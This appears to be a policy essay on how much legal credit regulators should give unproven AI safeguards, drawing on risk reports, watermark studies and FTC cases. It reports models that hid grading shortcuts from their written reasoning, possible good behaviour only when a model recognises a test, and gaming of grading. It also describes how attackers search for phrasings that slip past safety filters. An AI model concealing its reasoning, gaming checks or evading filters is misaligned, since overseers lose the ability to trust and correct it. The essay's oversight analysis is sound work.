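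Anthropic's interpretability team is making progress towards safety measures that can be taken as proof, but hasn't reached that point. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and that the team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on its systems, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

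A regulator who heard only that Anthropic monitors the inside of its models would have marked internal monitoring as done and might have relaxed another requirement in return. The team's own assessment is a reason not to relax it. A second safeguard is worth having even if it misses a good deal, as long as nobody weakens the first because of it.

A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text is hard to check because a translation can read well and still be wrong. A second translator can check a translation from French against the original, but nobody has an agreed reading of a model's internal activity to compare with. Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to have a hidden goal they chose, then testing whether the tool finds it. The tool's success rate on these planted goals would be much better evidence of compliance than a description of the tool, though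 goals that arise by accident may not look the same as planted ones.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it has never offered these monitors as proof. It published the limitation itself, and if regulators punished companies for doing so, companies would learn not to publish such limitations.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading it is one of the easiest ways to catch a model doing something it shouldn't, such as taking a shortcut that satisfies the grader without solving the problem.

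*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 13 October 2026) describes how this can go wrong. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The training had partly taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but a regulator tracking only the first figure would have concluded that training had fixed more than half of the problem. The regulator would also have been less able to notice the mistake, because anyone reading the model's reasoning after the change would have found fewer shortcuts there and taken this as confirmation.

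Google could discover the rest only because it could identify shortcuts without relying on the model's own account. Regulators should ask companies for the same kind of independent check. For a coding task, for example, someone can inspect the finished program to see whether it solves the problem or merely passes the tests. A company that counts misbehaviour only by reading the model's reasoning can't tell whether the model has improved or become less open.

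Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is sensible, but the penalty reached the reasoning by mistake, so a regulator can't rely on the policy alone and would have to ask what happened in each training run. The problem isn't confined to Google. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a section of Anthropic's August report about written reasoning exposed to grading pressure.

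Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first finding is reassuring, but the tests were behavioural, and the model may have recognised them as tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies usually combine several kinds of evidence into an argument that the overall risk is acceptable. Anthropic has published one of the most detailed examples, a 186-page report from August 2026 that covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

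Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the case on misalignment from eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which a model would need to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The third is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support that third claim:

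- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training designed to be adversarial
- the particular way Anthropic trained the models in question
- its assessment of how those models behave

Anthropic judges that each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that the four together make it "very unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only to the extent that they are independent. If each of four independent checks would miss a problem half the time, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. If the checks share a weakness, four may be little better than one. For example, if Anthropic's earlier and current models all behave well whenever they recognise a test, they could have misled Anthropic in the same way.

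METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

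Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Anthropic may have had better evidence that they didn't see. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A regulator that recorded only that the risk was low and that an outside reviewer agreed would have missed nearly everything useful in the review. The two organisations reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and those reasons determine how long the conclusion will remain valid.

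### Why a correct conclusion can expire

There are roughly three reasons to believe that a model won't cause a catastrophe: it can't, it has no tendency to, or something would stop it. It matters a lot which of these keeps the risk low, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of serious covert harm, a 20% chance that it would attempt it if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%, fifty times as high.

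The first assessment was correct, but it relied almost entirely on what the model couldn't do, and that reasoning applied only to that model. Someone who read "0.1%" as a measure of how good the safeguards were would have been badly wrong about the next model.

Evidence about capability is also becoming harder to collect. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tests were meant to set an upper limit on what the model could do, but they failed to do so. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested. METR (2026) still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend and partly because Anthropic provided a small amount of extra information. This is a reasonable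 judgement, but it relied partly on the trend for evidence that a test used to provide. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

When a test stops being informative, companies need other evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate AI research, but the models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. These employees probably knew the models better than almost anyone outside the company, but they work for the company whose risk is being judged, and outsiders can't repeat a survey of their impressions as they could repeat a test.

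By the August report, the margin had narrowed further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator that treated "low risk" as a pass would have seen no change, even though, on METR's reading, the warning may have been due.

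The public can check little of this. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published the same day in November. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

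### What Anthropic replies

Anthropic doesn't claim to have proved its models safe. Its August report lists four limitations of the misalignment argument, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. These limitations are close to METR's concerns. The dispute is largely over how much confidence to place in the argument after accepting them.

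Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that it therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. It said the November redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The concern is legitimate, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers who can't see the material can't tell which reason applied to a given passage.

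In his reply to critics, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly accepted commercial costs for safety. For example, he says the company introduced strong biological safeguards on its models after worrying trial results and after seeing and blocking possible attempts at misuse. Such costly decisions are good evidence that a company takes a risk seriously, but weaker evidence that its safeguards worked throughout. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a *classifier*, software that screens for dangerous content, and made its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons less favourable as a result. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap while it lasted. A regulator who had accepted the classifier as proof during those months would have relied on a protection that was partly missing, even though the company would have offered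 it sincerely.

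## How much legal weight should an unproven technique carry?

A regulator can err by relying on an unproven technique that fails, as it would have done with Anthropic's classifier during the eleven-month gap, or by rejecting one that would have helped. Some people would give a technique no legal credit until it passes a test. Others would require it now and expect the requirement to improve it. A third group would accept it only alongside other safeguards.

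### Give no credit until it works

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that if a regulator accepts a company's announcement of a watermark, the company has little commercial reason to go further. They call this "symbolic compliance". The company gets much of the reputational benefit of a watermark by announcing one. A strong watermark that others can check costs more and carries risks, because attackers can learn from a public detector and users may move to a competitor that doesn't mark its output.

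They also ran a small test on five outputs each from a text, an audio, an image and a video watermark, making ordinary changes such as paraphrasing, compression and added noise. For text and audio, the detectors found nine of the ten original outputs but only one of the 20 altered ones. For images and video, they found all ten originals and 19 of the 20 altered ones. A larger run, with 500 marked outputs per method, showed the same difference. A rule that gives credit for "a watermark" therefore gives the same credit to methods that perform very differently.

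The researchers would keep watermarks but require them to pass a test in sensitive settings such as elections and education. After ordinary edits, the detector must find at least 90% of watermarked outputs while flagging no more than 1% of unmarked ones, and an accredited auditor must confirm the result. Today's text watermarks would fail. The researchers think standards bodies could choose provisional benchmarks within a year, but that enforcement in high-risk areas would take two to four years.

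The pass mark would mean little unless the test were also specified. In this work, the detector for SynthID-Text identified 87% of unedited passages of up to 200 tokens from Google's Gemma model, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Those passages were continuations of web text. In the September 2026 study, Nemecek and colleagues tested answers to questions and found a detection rate of 39% for the same method, model and false-positive rate at 200 tokens. A company free to choose its own prompts could therefore pick the ones that produced the figure it wanted to report.

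The other argument for waiting is false assurance. Research has found that putting warnings on some fake headlines makes people more likely to believe the ones without warnings. Nemecek and colleagues blame false confidence on unaudited watermarks, so they argue for stricter standards. Stricter standards would help but probably wouldn't solve the problem. If marking became reliable, readers would have better grounds to trust unmarked text, and the few fakes that went unmarked might be more convincing.

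A company that gets no credit for a technique may decide not to use it. Researchers would then have no deployed system to test, and the technique could stay unproven for years.

### Require it now

According to the 2026 revision of the paper by Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI held back its text watermark in 2024 and deployed one in 2026, but only in the EU or for users who opt in. The EU limit suggests that the law prompted the deployment.

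In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposed making detection a condition of releasing a model to the public. Fábrega and colleagues explain that a legal requirement may be necessary because marking seems unlikely to serve providers' business interests, so providers may put other priorities first without outside pressure. They add that legislation could speed up the development of common standards.

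The best precedent is *technology-forcing* regulation. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines this as a limit that companies must meet by a set date with technology that works experimentally but isn't yet widely used commercially.

In the 1950s, Los Angeles County's lawyers told a county official that he couldn't require emission controls on new cars until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". Progress was slow, and in 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, although nobody yet knew how carmakers would achieve this.

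The share of new cars in the United States with catalytic converters rose from zero in 1974 to more than 80% in 1975. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* credits the converter with making cars on the road today 99% cleaner than in 1970.

#### The carmakers' appeal

Congress had allowed carmakers to ask for a one-year suspension if they had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available. Several asked in 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused, and they appealed. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) sets out what each side stood to lose.

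The EPA had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to meet them. The EPA adjusted the data using assumptions about fuel, maintenance and catalyst wear, and predicted that the carmakers could comply. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had concluded that the technology was not yet available.

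An EPA official argued that wrongly refusing to suspend the limits was a safer mistake than wrongly suspending them. If it turned out that no carmaker could comply, the agency could relax the limits later, but it probably couldn't take back a suspension that carmakers didn't need.

The court thought that if the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute, Ford would suffer for having made the most progress. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the cleaner cars of the time cost more and drove worse. The court also found that a year's delay would do fairly little environmental damage, because 1974 models already had to be much cleaner than uncontrolled cars. It sent the decision back to the EPA and suggested stricter interim limits as a condition of any suspension. In the court's view, a limited "safety valve" made it easier to enforce a demanding rule firmly.

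The full 90% cut came later than Congress had planned, but the catalysts arrived in 1975. Manheim (2023) criticizes the law in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, arguing that it changed how Congress writes laws, with unintended harm to government operations and environmental management.

#### What the precedent supports

The Clean Air Act is a precedent for demanding a result early, but not for accepting an unproven device as proof of that result. Congress set a percentage cut, the EPA turned it into grams per mile, and a carmaker got no credit for fitting a converter that didn't achieve it. A law that requires a watermark but accepts any kind gives companies credit whether or not the watermark works. The EU's "technically feasible" clause is closer to the Los Angeles lawyers' advice than to the 1970 law, because it doesn't require companies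 to use anything that isn't yet on the market.

A deadline also doesn't help if the requirement is impossible to meet. Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, no watermark can resist every attack, so a law requiring watermarks to do so would fail however long companies had. A minimum standard for surviving ordinary edits is more realistic, at least for images and video, where some methods already meet it.

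### Accept it only alongside other safeguards

Route Fifty's *AI and the new rules of digital trust* (2026) advises governments to treat a watermark as "a signal — not a verdict" and to keep human verification and due process. Fábrega and colleagues partly share this view. They want legislation to encourage marking, but think wider measures are also needed, such as teaching people that a video doesn't prove what it appears to show.

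Safeguards fail for different reasons. Metadata disappears when someone uploads a file, and a watermark is missing if the developer never added one. NIST guidance therefore recommends combining several methods.

A second layer helps much less if the same attack defeats both layers. In another experiment, Nemecek and colleagues had a second model paraphrase watermarked text, and the share of marked passages the detector found fell from 82% to between 5% and 7%. When the second model added its own watermark, a matching detector found about 40% of the passages, but the first mark was still almost gone. A second text watermark would therefore be a poor backup against paraphrasing. For a journalist, phoning the supposed source of a statement is a better backup because it doesn't depend on the wording.

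The weakness of this position is that it relies on everyone keeping the other safeguards. A company may cut the budget for an older measure once it has a new one to show, and inspectors may stop checking the older one.

### How much evidence should AI policy wait for?

These positions stem from a wider dispute about evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers wrote that year that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, wanted to rely on existing rules until people understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

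*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure or haven't happened yet. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation. The paper distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it, such as a duty to register a model or report incidents. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence.

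They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't refute the principle. Some of the disagreement is narrower than it looks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses evidence-generating policy as part of evidence-based policy, and attributes some of the confusion to incentives that leave developers knowing more than governments and the public.

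More evidence won't necessarily improve decisions if most of it comes from regulated companies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain influence through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

This dispute is mostly about how much evidence of a risk should justify a new duty. The two sides could still agree on how much evidence that a safeguard works should excuse a company from further action. Casper and colleagues want governments to act despite uncertainty, but that is no reason to trust an untested safeguard. The seventeen researchers want strong evidence before any commitment that is hard to reverse, and a safe harbour is hard to reverse because companies design their products around it.

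Labelling AI content is one of the 15 process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend, but it fits the category less well than the others. They say the worst effect of a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. But a label changes the product, and a wrong one can harm someone, so a labelling rule needs more evidence behind it.

### Five degrees of weight

Regulators have more choices than accepting or rejecting a technique.

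| Weight | What the company gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, though it may use the technique as an extra | Forensic detection under the EU's Code on marking |
| Factor that reduces penalties | A smaller fine if it breaks the law | Measures that a signatory to that Code has implemented |
| One required layer | It meets part of the duty | Metadata in China, where providers must also add visible labels |
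| Rebuttable presumption | The authority has to show that it failed to comply | Harmonised standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act |
| Conclusive safe harbour | The technique settles the matter | Recognised encryption of US patient records, which removes the duty to tell patients about a theft |

Reducing a penalty rewards effort without treating the technique as a success. Suppose an authority would normally fine a company €10 million, but takes off a fifth because the company tested its watermark honestly and published the poor results. The company still has to pay €8 million and fix the problem. The reduction should depend on the testing, because otherwise companies will get it just for announcing a technique.

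A rebuttable presumption is risky because the company often holds the evidence needed to rebut it. A conclusive safe harbour is riskier still, so it suits only techniques whose strength is well understood, such as encryption. The same technique can also carry different weight for different purposes, as SHA-1 did while NIST was retiring it.

### What the technique replaces

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of legal weight matters so much. A technique costs 10 to use and has a 40% chance of working, which would bring a benefit of 100. If it replaces another safeguard and fails, the loss is 80, because nothing else is there to catch the problem. If the company uses it alongside that safeguard, the loss from failure is only 10, perhaps from misplaced confidence and a few wrong results.

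| | Replaces the other safeguard | Added to it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit (40% of 100) | +40 | +40 |
| Cost | −10 | −10 |
| Expected loss from failure (60% of 80 or of 10) | −48 | −6 |
| Expected value | −18 | +24 |

The technique and its chance of working are the same in both columns, so the whole difference of 42 comes from *displacement*, meaning what people give up because they have the new technique. To break even, the technique needs a 50% chance of working as a replacement but only about 18% as an addition. A regulator who puts the chance between those figures should welcome the technique as an extra layer and refuse it as a substitute.

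The regulator also has to consider whether the company will keep the old safeguard. The expected value falls as the chance that the company will quietly drop it anyway rises, and reaches zero when that chance is about 57%. Inspectors therefore need to check the older safeguards as well as the new one. Displacement can also happen inside the authority, for example if inspectors check whether a company followed a code instead of testing its product.

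The example leaves out the money saved by dropping an expensive safeguard, and a saving of more than 18 would make replacement worthwhile. It also leaves out overlap between the two safeguards. If the old one already prevents most of the harm, adding the new technique may bring a benefit of less than 100, though in this example the addition is still worthwhile as long as the benefit is above 40.

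#### When nobody knows the probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI is meaningless because there is no past data to check the estimate against. The same objection applies to a monitor for hidden misalignment, but less to a watermark, which researchers can test thousands of times.

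A regulator can often decide without knowing the exact probability that a technique works. If experts' estimates run from 20% to 45%, adding the technique to the old safeguard is worthwhile at every point in that range, and replacing the safeguard never is. If they run from 5% to 90%, the range is too wide to support a decision, and the regulator should look for a better test.

The example also gives a rough value for such a test. If a perfect test showed in advance whether the technique worked, the regulator could accept it only when it did. The expected value would be 36 (40% of 90), which is 12 more than from adding the technique untested. A regulator who could only replace the old safeguard or refuse the new one would gain the full 36. Testing is therefore worth most when a company wants to drop an existing safeguard, provided that the losses from waiting for the result don't exceed the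 value of the test.

#### When the technique works only some of the time

The example treats a technique as either working or failing, but most techniques work in some cases and fail in others. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* suggests that watermarks could realistically identify most AI content from popular models but would be of limited use in high-stakes settings. The arithmetic would be the same if the 40% were the share of cases in which the technique works, but the average would mislead if the technique mostly caught harmless essays and mostly missed election fakes. A regulator should therefore do the calculation separately for each use.

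#### When the harm is permanent

The EPA official's question about which mistake the agency could correct matters even more for AI. If an authority finds that a watermark doesn't work, it can stop accepting it, and the harm may then stop growing. But the authority can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights because it trusts a new filter on the training data, and the harm from failure would be 60 instead of 10. The expected value is then minus 6. The developer kept every existing safeguard, but the filter took the place of a decision not to publish. When the possible harm is both severe and permanent, a regulator should also ask whether the worst case is tolerable, because a good average would not undo that harm.

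#### When other people bear the loss

Even when the total is positive, some people can end up worse off. Suppose the company receives 70 of the benefit and pays the cost of 10, while everyone else receives the other 30 and bears any loss from failure.

| Expected value | Replaces the other safeguard | Added to it |
|---|---|---|
| For the company | +18 | +18 |
| For everyone else | −36 | +6 |

The company does equally well whether the new technique is added to the old safeguard or replaces it, and does better with replacement if dropping the old safeguard saves money. It therefore should not be the one to decide whether the new technique is enough on its own.

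Even the plus 6 is an average across many people. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs gives the example of students wrongly implicated in misconduct by a faulty detector. Such a student gains almost nothing from a slightly more trustworthy internet and may lose a degree. Nemecek and colleagues warn that a person wrongly accused because of Claude's watermark could challenge the result only with the tools of the company that produced it. Before giving a detector any weight against individuals, a regulator should make sure that they can appeal to someone independent and can't be punished on the detector's result alone.

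## Who should prove that a technique works, and how much proof is enough?

Suppose a student appeals against a detector's result and nobody knows how reliable the detector is. The provider hasn't published the detector's error rates, the university hasn't tested it, and the student can't access it. The outcome depends on two legal burdens. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the risk of losing if the evidence is still unclear after everyone has presented it.

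The two burdens don't have to fall on the same party. A rule could require the provider to hand over its test results, and also let the student win if those results are inconclusive.

### Company, regulator or complainant?

| Who has to produce the evidence | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It holds the model, the keys and the records, and can test before release | It can choose flattering tests, and a small firm may struggle to pay for them |
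| The regulator | It can give every company the same test and gains nothing from a good result | It needs access, specialists and computing power |
| The complainant | It discourages baseless complaints | Most people can't see the system or afford to test it |

The case for making the company prove that a technique works is strongest where the company can easily produce the evidence and nobody else can. For example, only the company can easily produce answers from the same model with and without its watermark.

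The case for putting the burden of proof on the complainant is weakest. To prove her case, the hospital patient who wants her record removed from a trained model would need the model, the training records and probably a second model for comparison. A regulator can reasonably ask her to identify herself and explain why she thinks the hospital used her record, but not much more.

Companies often have to prove a negative. The hospital can't prove from the model's weights that it deleted her record, and no developer can try every prompt that might get past a filter. If the law demanded proof that no trace remains or that no attack will ever succeed, honest companies would fail along with dishonest ones. A regulator can instead ask a company to show something narrower, such as that it retrained from fresh weights without the record while an auditor watched, or that a skilled team spent 200 hours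 trying to extract the data and failed. The regulator then has to avoid treating the narrower claim as proof of the broader one.

The burden of proof should depend on what is being decided. A company that wants to drop another safeguard because it has a new technique should have to show that the technique works, since the company is asking for a benefit and could have run better tests. If an authority wants to fine a company for breaking the law, the authority should have to prove the violation. But that second rule, on its own, would reward a company for testing nothing, since the authority would have no bad results to find.

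### Evidence before the claim

US advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a performance claim when it makes the claim. The FTC still has to prove its case, but it can win by showing that the company lacked that evidence, without proving that the product fails.

The FTC used this approach against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint issued in August 2025, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models. Workado hadn't built or tested the underlying detection model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, but sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

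The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. If half the texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human ones. It would have been nearly useless to a marketer who wanted to catch AI text, but a student worried about a false accusation would have had less to fear from it.

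The FTC's own press release of April 2025 gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, but the complaint shows that 53% is the share of AI text the model caught. Regulators should therefore ask for the two error rates separately, because a single "accuracy" figure can mislead even the people enforcing the rule.

Workado settled, and the final order bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, the FTC announced. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) explains that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The company must keep the evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years.

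The most useful lesson for AI regulators is that evidence for a technique has to match how the technique will be used. Workado relied on real test results, but the tests covered a different kind of text.

#### The Pieces settlement

Texas reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. (A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by an AI model.) The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by the figures. The settlement carried no financial penalty.

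If Pieces uses such figures in its marketing, it must now either disclose what they mean and how it calculated them or, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), hire an independent auditor. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask to end them after one.

Pieces' account of its method shows why disclosure matters. The company says it picks summaries at random, a second AI system flags any that may contain a severe error, and a doctor reviews the flagged ones. If the second system misses half of the severe errors, no doctor sees those errors, and the true rate of severe errors is twice the published rate. A hospital can ask about this only if it knows how Pieces produced the published rate. The public record doesn't show whether that rate was right.

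#### Where the advertising model falls short

Advertising law covers only the claims a company chooses to make. A provider that says nothing about how well its watermark works has nothing to substantiate, so an AI rule would have to require the claim as well as the evidence. The rule could make each provider state what share of unedited 400-token passages its detector finds and what share of human-written passages it wrongly flags.

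The required quality of evidence is also unsettled. In its note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell expects regulators to want details of how a model was trained and tested, but says the standards are still developing. Pieces similarly argued in its defence that its industry has no common way to classify hallucinations.

Neither case cost the company much money. None of the nine provisions in Workado's order is a fine. If the worst outcome is an order to have evidence next time, some companies will risk making claims without it.

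### What outsiders can check

A duty to produce evidence is most useful where outsiders can check what the company produces. Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims about text watermarks into three groups:

| Who can check the claim | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens | Nothing |
| Outsiders, with the company's help | Claude's watermark doesn't make Claude's answers worse | Matched answers with and without the watermark |
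| Only institutions that don't yet exist | The watermark can't identify the user | An accredited auditor who can inspect how the company assigns its keys |

Some claims fall into two groups, one for the published method and one for the company's own product.

Who should bear the risk of unclear evidence seems to depend on the group. For the first, it hardly matters, since the regulator can check. For the second, a company that withholds the evidence should bear the risk, because it could have settled the question. The third is harder because a company may be telling the truth about its keys and have no way to prove it. Punishing the company would be unfair, but it shouldn't get legal credit for the claim until someone can inspect the keys.

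Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements to fill the gaps:

1. The company releases matched outputs, and a detector that gives a score as well as the thresholds that turn the score into a result.
2. It discloses its settings, including any cut-off below which it leaves predictable text unmarked, and how much of each kind of content falls below that cut-off.
3. Accredited auditors inspect how it manages its keys. The company also publishes its detector's error rates, and people can dispute a result without depending on the company alone.
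4. All companies follow one test protocol and report results by language and type of content.
5. Providers offer a common way to submit a text to any of their detectors and get a score with known error rates.

A company can meet the first two by itself. The other three need an auditor, a protocol and a place to agree on the interface. The EU already has a legal basis for some of this, because Article 50(7) of the AI Act lets the European Commission impose common rules if the Code of Practice proves inadequate.

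The first requirement carries a risk, because someone who can see a detector's score can change a few words, check whether the score has fallen, and repeat until the watermark is gone. Nemecek and colleagues suggest, as one option, giving scores only to accredited testers, which would reduce this risk. They see less risk in disclosing the settings, because the attacks that already work, such as paraphrasing, don't require knowing them.

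### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a university wants to know how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. It runs the detector on 300 randomly chosen essays that students wrote by hand in an exam hall, and the detector flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of getting no flags would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So the university can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

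In general, if *n* random trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives roughly p = 3/n.

| Random trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A single failure also weakens the result. With one wrong flag in 300 essays, the university could say only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

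The last row matches the figure Pieces advertised. To support it this way, doctors would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. A company with a budget for only 250 hours could check 3,000 summaries and, if none had a severe error, honestly make the weaker claim of a rate below one in 1,000.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are a random sample of the cases the claim covers. Results on English exam essays provide little evidence about other languages or about text that a model has polished. Testing a thousand near-copies of one essay also provides little more evidence than testing that essay once.

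It also fails if the company can repeat the test until the system passes. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300 trials. If the company runs the test 20 times, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean run to show the regulator. A regulator can prevent much of this by making companies register each test before they run it and report every result.

#### When someone is looking for the failure

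None of these bounds holds against an opponent who searches for failures. Suppose a filter blocks requests for help with a dangerous task, but one phrasing in a million gets through. A tester who tries 3,000 random phrasings has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%.

An attacker who chose phrasings at random could run three million automated attempts and have a 95% chance of getting past the filter. Attackers don't choose at random, though, and if the filter's replies show which attempts came close, the search may take only a few hundred. Once an attacker has found a phrasing that gets through, it works every time, and anyone who reads about it online can use it too. The filter's failure rate against those people is close to 100%, even though the tester's arithmetic was correct.

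The regulator needs tests by people who are trying to break the safeguard, even if the company has run 300,000 random trials. It also needs a record of the testers' skills, their access to the system, the hours they spent and the methods they used. If ten specialists fail after two weeks, the safeguard probably withstands people with similar skills and time. That result doesn't translate into a percentage, so a company shouldn't present it as one.

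When people have a reason to defeat a technique, a sensible standard of proof requires both random trials, which measure how well it works in ordinary use, and a separate attack exercise, which measures how much effort it takes to break. A company that supplies only the trials has left out the most important evidence for a safeguard against misuse.

### An economic model of unlearning audits

Regulators can't test everything, so they have to decide how often to inspect. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for machine unlearning as a game in which a company decides how thoroughly to unlearn the data that people have asked it to delete, and an auditor decides how many inspections to carry out.

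The company chooses ε, the limit on how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. A small ε means thorough unlearning but a less accurate model. Each inspection costs the auditor money. If any inspection fails, the company pays a fine and has to unlearn the data properly. In the main version of the model, the chance of catching the company is

1 − e^(−mε)

where *m* is the number of inspections. At ε = 1, three inspections catch it about 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the same confidence takes 30.

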